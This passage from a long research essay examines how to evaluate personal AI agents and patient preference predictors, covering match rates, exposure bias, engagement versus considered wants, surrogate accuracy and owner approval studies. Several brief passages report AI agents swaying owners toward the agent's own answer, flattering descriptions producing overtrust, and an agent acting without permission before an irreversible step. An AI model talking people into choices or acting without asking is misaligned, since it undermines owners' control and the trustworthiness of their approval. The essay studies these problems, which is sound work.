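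A third possibility is to measure how much worse the agent's item is for the owner. The loss is V(owner's item) − V(agent's item), where V is an item's value to her minus its price. Suppose she values a 4K screen at $60 more than an ordinary one, and the LG brand at $15 more than MSI. She bought a 4K LG monitor for $330, and two agents each pick a different monitor, so both score zero on exact match. The first picks a 4K MSI for $325, which is worth $15 less to her but is $5 cheaper, for a loss of $10. The second picks an ordinary LG for $310, which is worth $60 less to her but is $20 cheaper, for a loss of $40.

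This measure would make some low match rates look less worrying. Products that a shopper seriously considered are often close substitutes, so an agent that matches her choice only a quarter of the time may still leave her almost as well off. An agent that matches her nine times out of ten could do more harm if the one mismatch is a $900 ticket she can't return.

A loss can also be negative. If the 4K MSI costs $300, it is worth $15 more to her than the monitor she bought. The agent may have found a bargain that she missed, or her last MSI monitor may have broken after a month, which the formula doesn't include. We can't tell which from the log. The values also have to come from a model of her preferences, so they include any errors in the stated or inferred weights.

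Price alone would be a poor substitute for such a model. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only price, promotions and delivery terms, it identified the purchase in 58% of pairs. Given all the other product information instead, such as size, material and ingredients, it identified the purchase in 82%.

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) scores products against a checklist instead of using dollar values. For people with at least 100 Amazon reviews, GPT-5-mini turned each person's purchases and reviews into requirements about brand, price, other buyers' ratings, function, appearance, and delivery or seller. A language model checks the products an agent finds against these requirements, so the agent can get credit for a product the person never saw, from any shop on the web. But the score measures how well a product fits one model's description of the owner, as judged by another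 model. If the description omits her dislike of glossy screens, an agent loses no points for choosing one.

An agent that offers its owner a shortlist and leaves the purchase to her may only need to include the right product. In APeB, GPT-5.2 placed the purchased product among its top five in 78% of sessions with the vague query, compared with roughly 35% for random guesses.

### Choosing from what the shop displayed

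Even when a log records the products an owner saw, the shop's ranking system largely determines which products those were. Her purchase may be the best of the 14 she saw but only her tenth choice from the whole catalogue. If an agent picks her favourite from page six, the replay counts it as a mistake.

The problem gets worse if the researcher treats every product the shopper didn't buy as one she didn't want. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) calls the resulting error exposure bias. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that people also cause it themselves, by searching mostly for things they expect to like. APeB avoids the crudest form of this error because its shoppers had looked at all the alternatives. Large Behavior Model is more prone to it because it sampled from the products customers hadn't bought, and some customers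 may never have noticed them.

Statisticians can correct for uneven exposure with inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to responses that the log was unlikely to record. Suppose a shop sells 20 black teas and 80 green ones. It shows an owner each black tea with probability 0.5 and each green tea with probability 0.05. She sees 10 black teas and 4 green ones, and either buys or ignores each. An agent correctly predicts her response to 9 of the 10 black teas and 2 of the 4 green ones.

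The simple score is 11 out of 14, or 79%. Black teas make up most of what she saw but only a fifth of the stock. Each black tea in the log stands for 1/0.5 = 2 teas in the shop, and each green tea for 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted number of correct predictions is 9 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 58, so the estimated accuracy over all 100 teas is 58%.

In general, let c_i be 1 if the agent's prediction for item *i* is correct and 0 if not, and let P_i be the probability that the owner sees the item. For a shop with *N* items, the estimate is

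(1/N) × Σ c_i / P_i, summed over the items she saw.

Each item adds c_i / P_i with probability P_i and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore P_i × c_i / P_i = c_i, which is what it would contribute if she had seen everything. So the estimate is right on average, although the estimate from any single log may be far off.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested the method on film ratings whose true values they all knew. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, making high ones likelier to appear because people mostly watch and rate films they like. They then compared two sets of predictions. The first mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the second mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The first was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. Without weighting, the estimated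 errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look much better because its mistakes were on films that people hated and had seldom rated. With weighting, the average estimates were 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the true values.

This success depended on knowing the probabilities, which Schnabel and colleagues had set themselves. A shop that randomises part of its display also knows them. When owners do their own searching, the researcher has to estimate the probabilities, often without a record of what appeared on screen. If an owner finds a tea through the recommendation of a friend who knows her taste, and the estimates ignore friends' recommendations, the weighted result will still be biased.

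The method also fails if some items have no chance of appearing. If the shop never shows her its oolongs, reweighting the log can't show how she would have responded to them. An agent that searches other shops will often pick items she had no chance of seeing, so the log is least useful where the agent departs furthest from her usual shopping.

Rare items also make the estimate unstable. If the agent had been right about three of the four green teas instead of two, the estimate would have risen from 58% to 78%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *N* usually reduces this instability but introduces a small bias.

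Even a perfect estimate would measure how well the agent predicts the owner's response to each tea when every tea counts equally, not how often the agent matches her choice when she picks one tea from several. To estimate that match rate, the researcher would have to weight whole menus by the probability that the shop displayed them, and most combinations of 14 products never appear.

### Purchases and clicks that owners didn't want on reflection

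Even if a log is complete and the owner saw everything, she might have bought things she would rather not have bought. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been the right decision, but the host can't tell the two cases apart from how much the guest ate.

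Their model divides a person into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. A user goes through a series of posts or videos. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v on average and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user carries on only as long as each item appeals to system 1, which happens with probability p. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. If she uses the platform at all, then

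expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are as follows.

| q (lasting interest) | p (impulsive pull) | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but one session is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth 10. Operators of a platform that records only length can't tell which kind of session it has produced, even if they want to make users happy. An agent that learned from the log would have the same problem, and could get a perfect match rate by reproducing late-night browsing that wasted its owner's time.

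Impulsive choices are not always bad for people. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to resist. If v rises with p as 2 + 0.8p, and q is 0.8, the user does best when p is 0.5, where a session is worth 6 instead of 5. An agent that refused to buy anything its owner had ever bought on impulse would probably deprive her of some things she enjoys. Some readers will also reject the premise that only the forward-looking self has real preferences.

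In the model, System 2 decides whether to visit the platform, and when p rises a little beyond 0.83 in the example, the user stops coming altogether. A cancelled subscription may therefore reveal more about an owner's considered wants than the hours she spent using it.

Field evidence confirms a gap between what keeps people on a site and what they say they want, but its size depends on the content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. But when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations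 higher overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds the way they wanted them. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did. This gap is much larger than the one on Twitter, perhaps because arranging a feed takes more thought than rating a tweet.

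People's stated preferences may differ from what they would want after reflection. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets that the user had rated highest, it became less angry and less partisan. But the drop in partisanship came mainly from showing fewer tweets from political opponents, which some users might regret if they noticed. The young adults' feeds, by contrast, exposed them to opposing views about as much as before.

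How people are asked what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. People who filled in a structured form did not reliably prefer their feed to the baseline.

Shopping gives people more chances to stop than scrolling does, because they see a price and have to pay it. The gap between what owners buy and what they want is therefore probably smaller than the gap between what they click and what they want, but no replay has measured it. Order histories often record returns and cancellations, so a researcher could partly check for this gap by counting a returned coat, for example, as a purchase the agent should have avoided. Many regretted purchases would still count as correct answers because the owners never returned them.

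## How well relatives and algorithms predict patients' choices

Doctors can't ask a patient in a coma whether she would want a ventilator, so they usually ask her family. Researchers have tested how often relatives answer such questions correctly, and more recently whether an algorithm could do better. The accuracy figures are match rates, so they are evidence about what a patient would have chosen, not about whether she would approve of a relative's decision or benefit from it.

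### What relatives are supposed to do

Most American states direct clinicians to a surrogate when a patient can't decide, and rank the patient's relatives in case she hasn't named anyone. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if she were able to (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). A son deciding about dialysis for his comatose mother should ask what she would choose, even if he would choose something else for himself or for her. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites an influential version of the standard, which has surrogates ask what would happen "if the patient miraculously were to awaken for a few moments".

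*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) describes three legal standards for surrogates. If the patient left an advance directive, meaning written instructions for this situation, her surrogate should follow it. If she didn't, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means trying to choose what she would have chosen. If little is known about her preferences, the surrogate should act in her best interests. British law, however, combines the last two standards, and some American states are moving towards best interests.

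Not all surrogates follow the standard either. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Five of them saw no use for a tool that predicts the patient's choice, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

### How often relatives are right

Researchers can't ask an incapacitated patient what she wants, so they pose hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer. In one scenario that Shalowitz and colleagues quote, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months she is unlikely to wake. The patient says whether doctors should try to restart her heart if it stops, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. This is the same design as a held-out experiment, with a relative in place of the agent.

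A systematic review of 16 such studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment, so the figure is weak evidence of how well surrogates predict routine choices, such as which physiotherapist a patient would pick.

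In the review, neither of the two most popular remedies made surrogates more accurate. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors predicted patients' choices less accurately than relatives did. Howard and colleagues add that giving surrogates information about the prognosis, with exercises to clarify the patient's values, hasn't improved their predictions.

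*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a later review of 34 articles, found similar rates of agreement but leaves it less clear what improves them. The median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. The full range was 33% to 100%, but both extremes came from a single study of 14 pairs, by Volandes. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. A husband and wife who only hear a description may imagine quite different illnesses, and some of their mismatches would then come from that rather than from a misjudged preference. With only 14 pairs, though, the true effect of the video could be far smaller.

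The evidence is mixed on whether conversations between patients and surrogates improve predictions. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates were unsure less often when the patient had discussed their preferences, but they were wrong just as often. Pairs who talk in detail may also differ from others in ways that make prediction easier, so Sulmasy's result doesn't show that a conversation would help pairs who have avoided one.

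Some surrogates know which values matter to a patient but not how much they matter. In Whitlatch's study of 267 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were generally right about which values were important, but they underestimated the importance of 16 out of 24. Such errors could easily reverse a choice between two treatments, as a shift of four percentage points reversed the choice between the hotels.

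Clayton and colleagues also looked for a shared definition of agreement between patients and surrogates, and found none that applied beyond a single study. They propose one that requires the surrogate to understand the patient's values and preferences and be willing to act on them. The definition needs to include willingness because a daughter may know exactly what her father wants and still be unable to bring herself to do it.

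### Projection and caution

Relatives who don't know what a patient would want often predict what they would want themselves, which psychologists call projection. Projection is more accurate than always predicting the most common answer only if relatives' wishes are similar enough to patients'. If their wishes are unrelated, projection is less accurate, just as an agent that mixed comedies and documentaries at random did worse than one that always picked a comedy.

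Batteux and colleagues compared people's choices for themselves with their choices for a partner. The 12 couples were mostly in their sixties and seventies and had been together for 41 years on average. Each person imagined an illness that would kill the patient without a burdensome treatment. The treatment's chance of success fell from 90% to 10% in steps of 10 percentage points. If it failed, the patient would die in one scenario, be bedbound in another and be left unaware in the third. Someone who accepted the treatment at 40% but refused it at 30% had a threshold of 35%.

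The analysis left out one couple with very unusual health preferences. The other 22 people accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of recovery almost nine points lower than they required for themselves. The thresholds they chose for their partner were closest to the partner's own when treatment failure meant death, and were about 14 or 15 points further off when it meant surviving with an impairment.

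Pure projection can't explain this, since it would give the same threshold for both people. In the interviews, participants said they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. Batteux and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people avoided a risk of death more for someone else than for themselves, even though they predicted that the other person's preferences were like their own. Those surrogates apparently chose something safer than they thought the other person wanted.

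A mismatch can therefore come from a wrong prediction or from a decision not to act on a correct one. The standard studies ask surrogates to predict, whereas Batteux and colleagues asked them to decide and never mentioned substituted judgment. A personal agent might likewise predict correctly that its owner would take the short connection, but still book the later flight when it has her credit card, so a researcher needs to test it in the role it will have.

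### Predicting from what most people want

If relatives are right only about two thirds of the time, a simple rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues built one from published surveys of Americans, most of whom regard being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and that she doesn't otherwise. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so they had the rule predict acceptance when the prognosis was worded positively and refusal when it was worded negatively.

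On the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Unlike the common-answer baseline in the emergency-room stroke study, this rule came from outside surveys, which makes it a fairer test of what a hospital could do with a new patient.

The rule and the relatives can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The rule makes the same prediction for everybody in a given scenario, so it is always wrong about patients who want to be kept alive in a coma. If relatives correctly identified some of these patients, they must have made more mistakes than the rule about patients with typical wishes. That is a reason to give relatives the statistic and let them overrule it, which is one of the uses Shalowitz and colleagues suggest. In Howard and colleagues' interviews,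 21 of the 26 surrogates supported using such a tool if it made them more accurate, but they wanted to decide how to use it.

A more refined version, called a patient preference predictor, would use the patient's characteristics. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments to learn which preferences go with age, sex, religion and so on. The first predictor to use machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It drew on a survey of 1,811 older Swiss adults and predicted whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic facts, another used data likely to be in a medical record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, and the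 best was 70.6% accurate.

This score also needs to be compared with a baseline. In the same Swiss survey, *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of 1,430 respondents wanted CPR. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* puts the share at 65.2%, after weighting a slightly different sample to represent the population. Predicting "yes" for everyone would be right roughly 59% to 65% of the time, and the predictor improves on that by about 5 to 12 points. The choice of question affects accuracy at least as much as the method does. In the same survey, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if the risk of permanent mental incapacity were high, so a researcher who tested only that question could report 92% accuracy without using any data about individuals.

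### Predictors built on one person's data

Some ethicists object to demographic predictors even if they are accurate. They think respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding on the basis of her own values, not on whether most women of her age refuse a treatment. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model further trained on one person's emails, health records, questionnaires and other data to answer as that person would. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), and note that two of those critics, Starke and Jox, helped to develop the Swiss predictor.

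Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a P4 is unnecessary when a patient has left relevant statements and unhelpful when they haven't. Suppose a man once wrote to a friend that he would never want to live on a ventilator. His family would learn more from reading the email than from a model's prediction, because they would see when he wrote it, to whom, and whether he was joking. Training a model on his emails discards most of this context. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer in his style, but its content will come from patterns in the general population, which is what P4 was supposed to avoid. Marchegiani would rather have a tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them to the family word for word.

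Marchegiani seems to be right about a single clear statement. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is many small clues, none of which settles the question. In the lottery experiment, 13 past choices together improved the predictions by nine points. A family can't easily combine hundreds of remarks about pain, independence and hospitals in this way. But those lottery choices closely resembled the ones the model had to predict, and the digital twins given hundreds of answers on other subjects were hardly more accurate than twins given only demographic facts. A model given someone's shopping history and holiday emails is probably closer to the twins given answers on other subjects than to the lottery model.

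There is little direct evidence on medical choices. Earp and colleagues and Marchegiani both treat the first version of Park and colleagues' interview study as if its agents had predicted about 85% of answers correctly, but that figure was relative to how consistently people answered the same questions two weeks apart. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of synthetic cancer patients' choices. However, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues), describes the earlier preference data as homogeneous. If the patients mostly wanted the same things, the model could have predicted their choices well without distinguishing between them.

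In a small Singapore study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 adults aged 40 or over train an agent based on GPT-4o to decide about CPR for them. Participants picked the activities and goals of care that mattered to them and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they made their own choice, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. The agent used their feedback in the next round.

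Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports this figure as the agreement between participants and the system. The figure measures how often participants endorsed the agent's recommendation, and it includes nine cases in which the participant had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation, then accepted it after reading the reasons. The agent matched the participant's own choice in the other 56 cases, a match rate of 74.7%.

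The agent's 56 matches are only three more than giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have produced. With 15 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from about 64% to 85%, so the agent could be worse than a typical relative or much better. The study shows that people will work with such an agent and that an approval rate can be 12 points higher than a match rate for the same 75 decisions, but it can't show that the agent learned anything about individuals.

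### Answers given in health

All these studies score predictions against what people say they would choose if they had an illness they don't have, or don't yet have in that form. People do give these answers, but the studies use them in place of a choice that the patient will never make.

Healthy people often don't understand the treatment they are accepting or refusing. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates*, only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive CPR and go home. Those who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for health and social factors. The predictor trained on the same survey therefore learns what people choose when most of them overestimate how well CPR works. This is their unaided choice, in the terms used for the flight booking, and a doctor who wanted to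 know their informed choice would need different data.

Preferences can also change before a patient falls ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a literature review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' end-of-life wishes are stable but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. In Singapore, a few paragraphs of reasoning persuaded people to switch to the opposite choice in nine cases. A relative who predicts 68% of a patient's answers may therefore be doing better than it sounds, because the patient herself might not repeat some of the answers the relative got wrong.

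Surrogates may do worse in a real emergency than in a study. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that stress and sorrow may make it harder for surrogates to reason clearly, and that they may struggle with the medical facts. *Patient preference predictors revisited* similarly criticizes algorithms for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. After a severe brain injury, for example, doctors may need a decision before anyone can tell how much the patient will recover.

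A better test would compare predictions with what patients say when they recover. Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, is developing models that predict patients' preferences, and hopes they will be right about two thirds of the time. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. This leaves out everyone who died, including those who died because someone correctly predicted they would refuse treatment. Most survivors had the treatment and may be glad of it, so their answers are likely to make a model that favours treatment look more accurate than it is.

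Even a survivor's answer isn't conclusive, because a serious illness can change people so much that they may answer differently than they would have before. Earp and colleagues note this problem and suggest also studying people who are about to lose capacity, by asking for their preferences shortly beforehand and comparing them with predictions made from older data. This would reduce the time between the answer and the decision but not eliminate it.

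### Whether there is anything to predict

Nobody can observe what the patient would have chosen, and *What the patient would have decided*, by Broström and co-authors, raises the deeper objection that there may be no determinate fact to observe. Suppose a woman who has had dementia for eight years develops pneumonia, and her daughter tries to imagine her waking for a few moments to decide about antibiotics. She might accept or refuse them depending on whether she wakes with the outlook she had eight years ago or one that has aged with her, whether she knows what those years have been like, whether she is frightened, and whether her daughter is in the room. If nothing settles which conditions apply, "what she would have chosen" has no single answer, and a better predictor wouldn't help.

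One reply is to specify the conditions, as Earp and colleagues do by aiming to predict the preferences that the patient most likely held or endorsed when she was last autonomous. The question is then about her actual past rather than an imagined awakening, which answers the objection for anyone who had a view. But many people have never considered whether they would want antibiotics in advanced dementia. If people partly construct their preferences when asked, as the studies of conjoint questionnaires suggest, a patient who was never asked may not have had one.

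Another reply is that the imagined conditions often make no difference to the choice. Howard and colleagues mention Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances. Such a patient would refuse whether she woke calm or frightened, so there is a fact about what she would have chosen even though her awakening is imaginary. Bernheim and Rangel's procedure, which counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, could be extended to imagined conditions. A surrogate would then say that the patient would have refused only if this were true under every reasonable version of the question. Otherwise, the surrogate would admit that substituted judgment gives no answer.

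That may be too strict. If the woman with pneumonia would refuse antibiotics under nine out of ten reasonable versions, it seems perverse to treat her case like one that splits evenly. A surrogate could choose what she would choose under most versions, much as an agent matches its owner most often by always picking the option its owner picks 90% of the time. But somebody has to decide which versions are reasonable and how much each one counts, and information about the patient can't fully settle that.

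Earp and colleagues also reply that the uncertainty comes from the patient's incapacity, so it affects relatives, algorithms and doctors alike, and no alternative standard removes it. They conclude that researchers should compare the methods using the best approximations they have. This is a good answer to the objection that we can't know what the patient would have chosen, but a weaker one to the objection that there is no fact to know. A good score on hypothetical scenarios shows only that a method can predict answers that exist, so it doesn't carry over to cases where there is no answer.

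The objection is weaker against measuring personal agents, because their owners are awake. A researcher can fix the conditions and let the owner choose. Her choice is then a fact, even if she would have chosen differently under other conditions.

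## Asking owners afterwards whether they approve

An owner can look at what her agent chose and say whether she endorses it, meaning that she approves of the choice. The endorsement rate is direct evidence of how often she approves of the agent's choices. It is weaker evidence of how often the agent chooses what she would have chosen, and weaker still of how well its choices serve her.

Asking an owner whether she approves of a finished booking takes her a few seconds, whereas a held-out choice requires her to do the shopping herself. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video service that shows its users a short questionnaire while they watch. Their answers correlated strongly with their later behavior.

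Researchers can also ask about real decisions, including ones they could never stage, and an owner can approve a choice she would never have thought of. The traveller who would have booked the 7:30 may be delighted with the 9:45, which a match rate would count as an error. Owners can also use everything they know to judge a choice, so the employee with two snowboards could have spotted the problem at once.

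### Approval without agreement

In the Singapore study of agents that decide about resuscitation, participants made their own choice before they judged the agent's, so the study shows how endorsement can differ from matching. The table below groups its 75 decisions by whether the agent's choice matched the participant's and whether the participant endorsed it, with an everyday example of each combination.

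| | Owner approves | Owner does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's choice matches hers** | 56 (it books her usual flight) | 0 (it repeats a purchase she regrets) |
| **Agent's choice differs from hers** | 9 (it finds a better flight, or she doesn't see that it is worse) | 10 (it books the wrong day) |

The gap between the two rates depends only on the cells where approval and matching disagree:

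approval rate − match rate = (differs but approved − matches but not approved) / all decisions

The difference between the approval and match rates here is (9 − 0)/75, or 12 percentage points. Equal rates would not prove that owners approved only the choices that matched their own, because ten approved choices that didn't match would cancel out ten matching choices that weren't approved.

An agent that improves on its owner's choice and an agent that talks her into a worse one both add to the count in the bottom-left cell. Participants in Singapore who changed their minds may have learned something from the agent's reasons or given in. A researcher could test this by showing them an equally well-written case for their original choice. If they switched back, their approval would depend mostly on which argument they had read last.

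Owners can also disapprove of a choice that was right. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students generally rated a general-purpose agent's work as successful but regretted that it had acted without permission. One student had started sending a message but still expected the agent to check again before the step that couldn't be undone. "Do you approve?" combines two questions, so a survey about a flight booking, for example, should ask separately whether the owner wanted that flight and whether the agent should have booked it without asking.

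### Weaker agents in Project Deal

If approval is a good measure of an agent's work, owners should approve less when the agent does worse. Anthropic secretly tested this in a trading experiment with 69 employees, giving each $100 and running four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

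Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Participants saw their results from all four markets and rated them before they learned which was real.

Having Haiku as an agent instead of Opus cost people money. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (the average price was about $20). Opus also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

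The fairness ratings didn't reflect this. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning an even deal. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked Opus's bundle of deals higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

Anthropic says that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That may be true, but 28 people are too few to establish it. The 17 who ranked the Opus bundle higher make up 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 76%, so the result is compatible with either indifference or a clear preference for Opus. Statistical significance would have required 20 of the 28. Even if 70% of people in general would rank the Opus bundle higher, a sample of this size would fall short of that number about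 half the time. Satisfaction with individual deals was also 0.2 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, but the margin of error was about half a point either way.

The fairness averages are also hard to interpret. If one end of the scale means unfair to the buyer and the other means unfair to the seller, ratings of Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would fall toward opposite ends and could average out to 4. Those who ranked Haiku's bundle higher may also have had good reason to, since the bundles contained different things and someone might sensibly pay a few dollars more for the one she liked.

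The experiment shows that a survey of this size can miss a real loss in price if the loss is too small or too well hidden among other differences. Its participants were also volunteers, who may be easier to please. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports something similar for people seeking comfort. Forty-six percent of the participants said they would pay for such an agent, though their answer didn't commit them to paying.

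### Agents that owners helped to design

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) compared approval with agreement directly, but for only 12 people in the UK. They helped design agents that could make household energy decisions for them, such as choosing a tariff. GPT-5 first wrote a description of each person from a survey about their values, personality and home. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered a few energy questions, and read their agent's answers to the same questions. When the answers differed too much, Fell revised the description and, if time allowed, ran the agent again. Later, participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

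Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. In the interviews, eight had been positive about the agent overall, two had been lukewarm and two critical.

Agreement varied much more on the new scenarios, with some agents taking their owner's side throughout and others hardly ever. Agents matched their owners most often on questions where most participants gave the same answer, such as whether households should be able to pay to avoid a blackout. On those questions, an agent could have matched most owners without knowing anything about them.

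Several of the differences ran in one direction:

- Some participants neither supported nor opposed a proposal. No agent ever gave that answer, and agents were also more likely to express strong views.
- One proposal would slow down the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner against.
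- Asked how large a discount to request on electricity from a local school, from 0 to 10 pence a unit, people gave widely varying answers. The agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale.

Complete reversals were rare. In only one case did an agent strongly support something that its owner strongly opposed, or the other way round.

Participants rated their agents at the end of the survey with the new scenarios, before seeing how the agents had answered it. Their ratings were therefore based on the interview, in which Fell had adjusted the agents to agree with them. This helps explain why approval was high even though agreement was mixed.

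Some participants also shifted their views towards the agent's answers. One favoured a cheaper tariff for poor households if they used power off-peak, partly because it might stop people watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it would be for these households to change their routines. The participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". An approval rate counts this as a success, while a match rate based on the participant's first answer counts at least part of it as a failure.

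Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as uniquely true of themselves (the Barnum effect), and they value things more when they helped to make them. Fell's study doesn't separate these causes. Fell adds that few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so their answers in the later survey aren't a fixed standard either. One agent learned in the interview that its owner opposed discounted tariffs for poor households. It then opposed one in the survey, but the owner was neutral. Without asking people the same questions twice, we can't tell how many of the mismatches came from the agents and how many from people changing their minds.

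### Failing to notice a different choice

An owner may approve a choice because she doesn't notice that it differs from what she wanted. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

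Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting everything they mentioned later. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall's group call this choice blindness. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were very different.

The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people taste jams and smell teas, then swapped the samples before they tried their favourite again. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared replies written by AI and then had to justify their choices. On four trials each, the page showed the reply they had rejected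 as if they had chosen it, and they did not object to 91% of these swaps. However, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the trick, so some people may notice a swap without objecting.

Owners who delegate have even less to compare the outcome with than participants in choice blindness experiments, because they never made a choice themselves. But a stranger's face matters little a minute later, whereas most people would notice a flight to the wrong city. Choice blindness is therefore a better reason to doubt owners' approval of a hotel or a jam than of a holiday.

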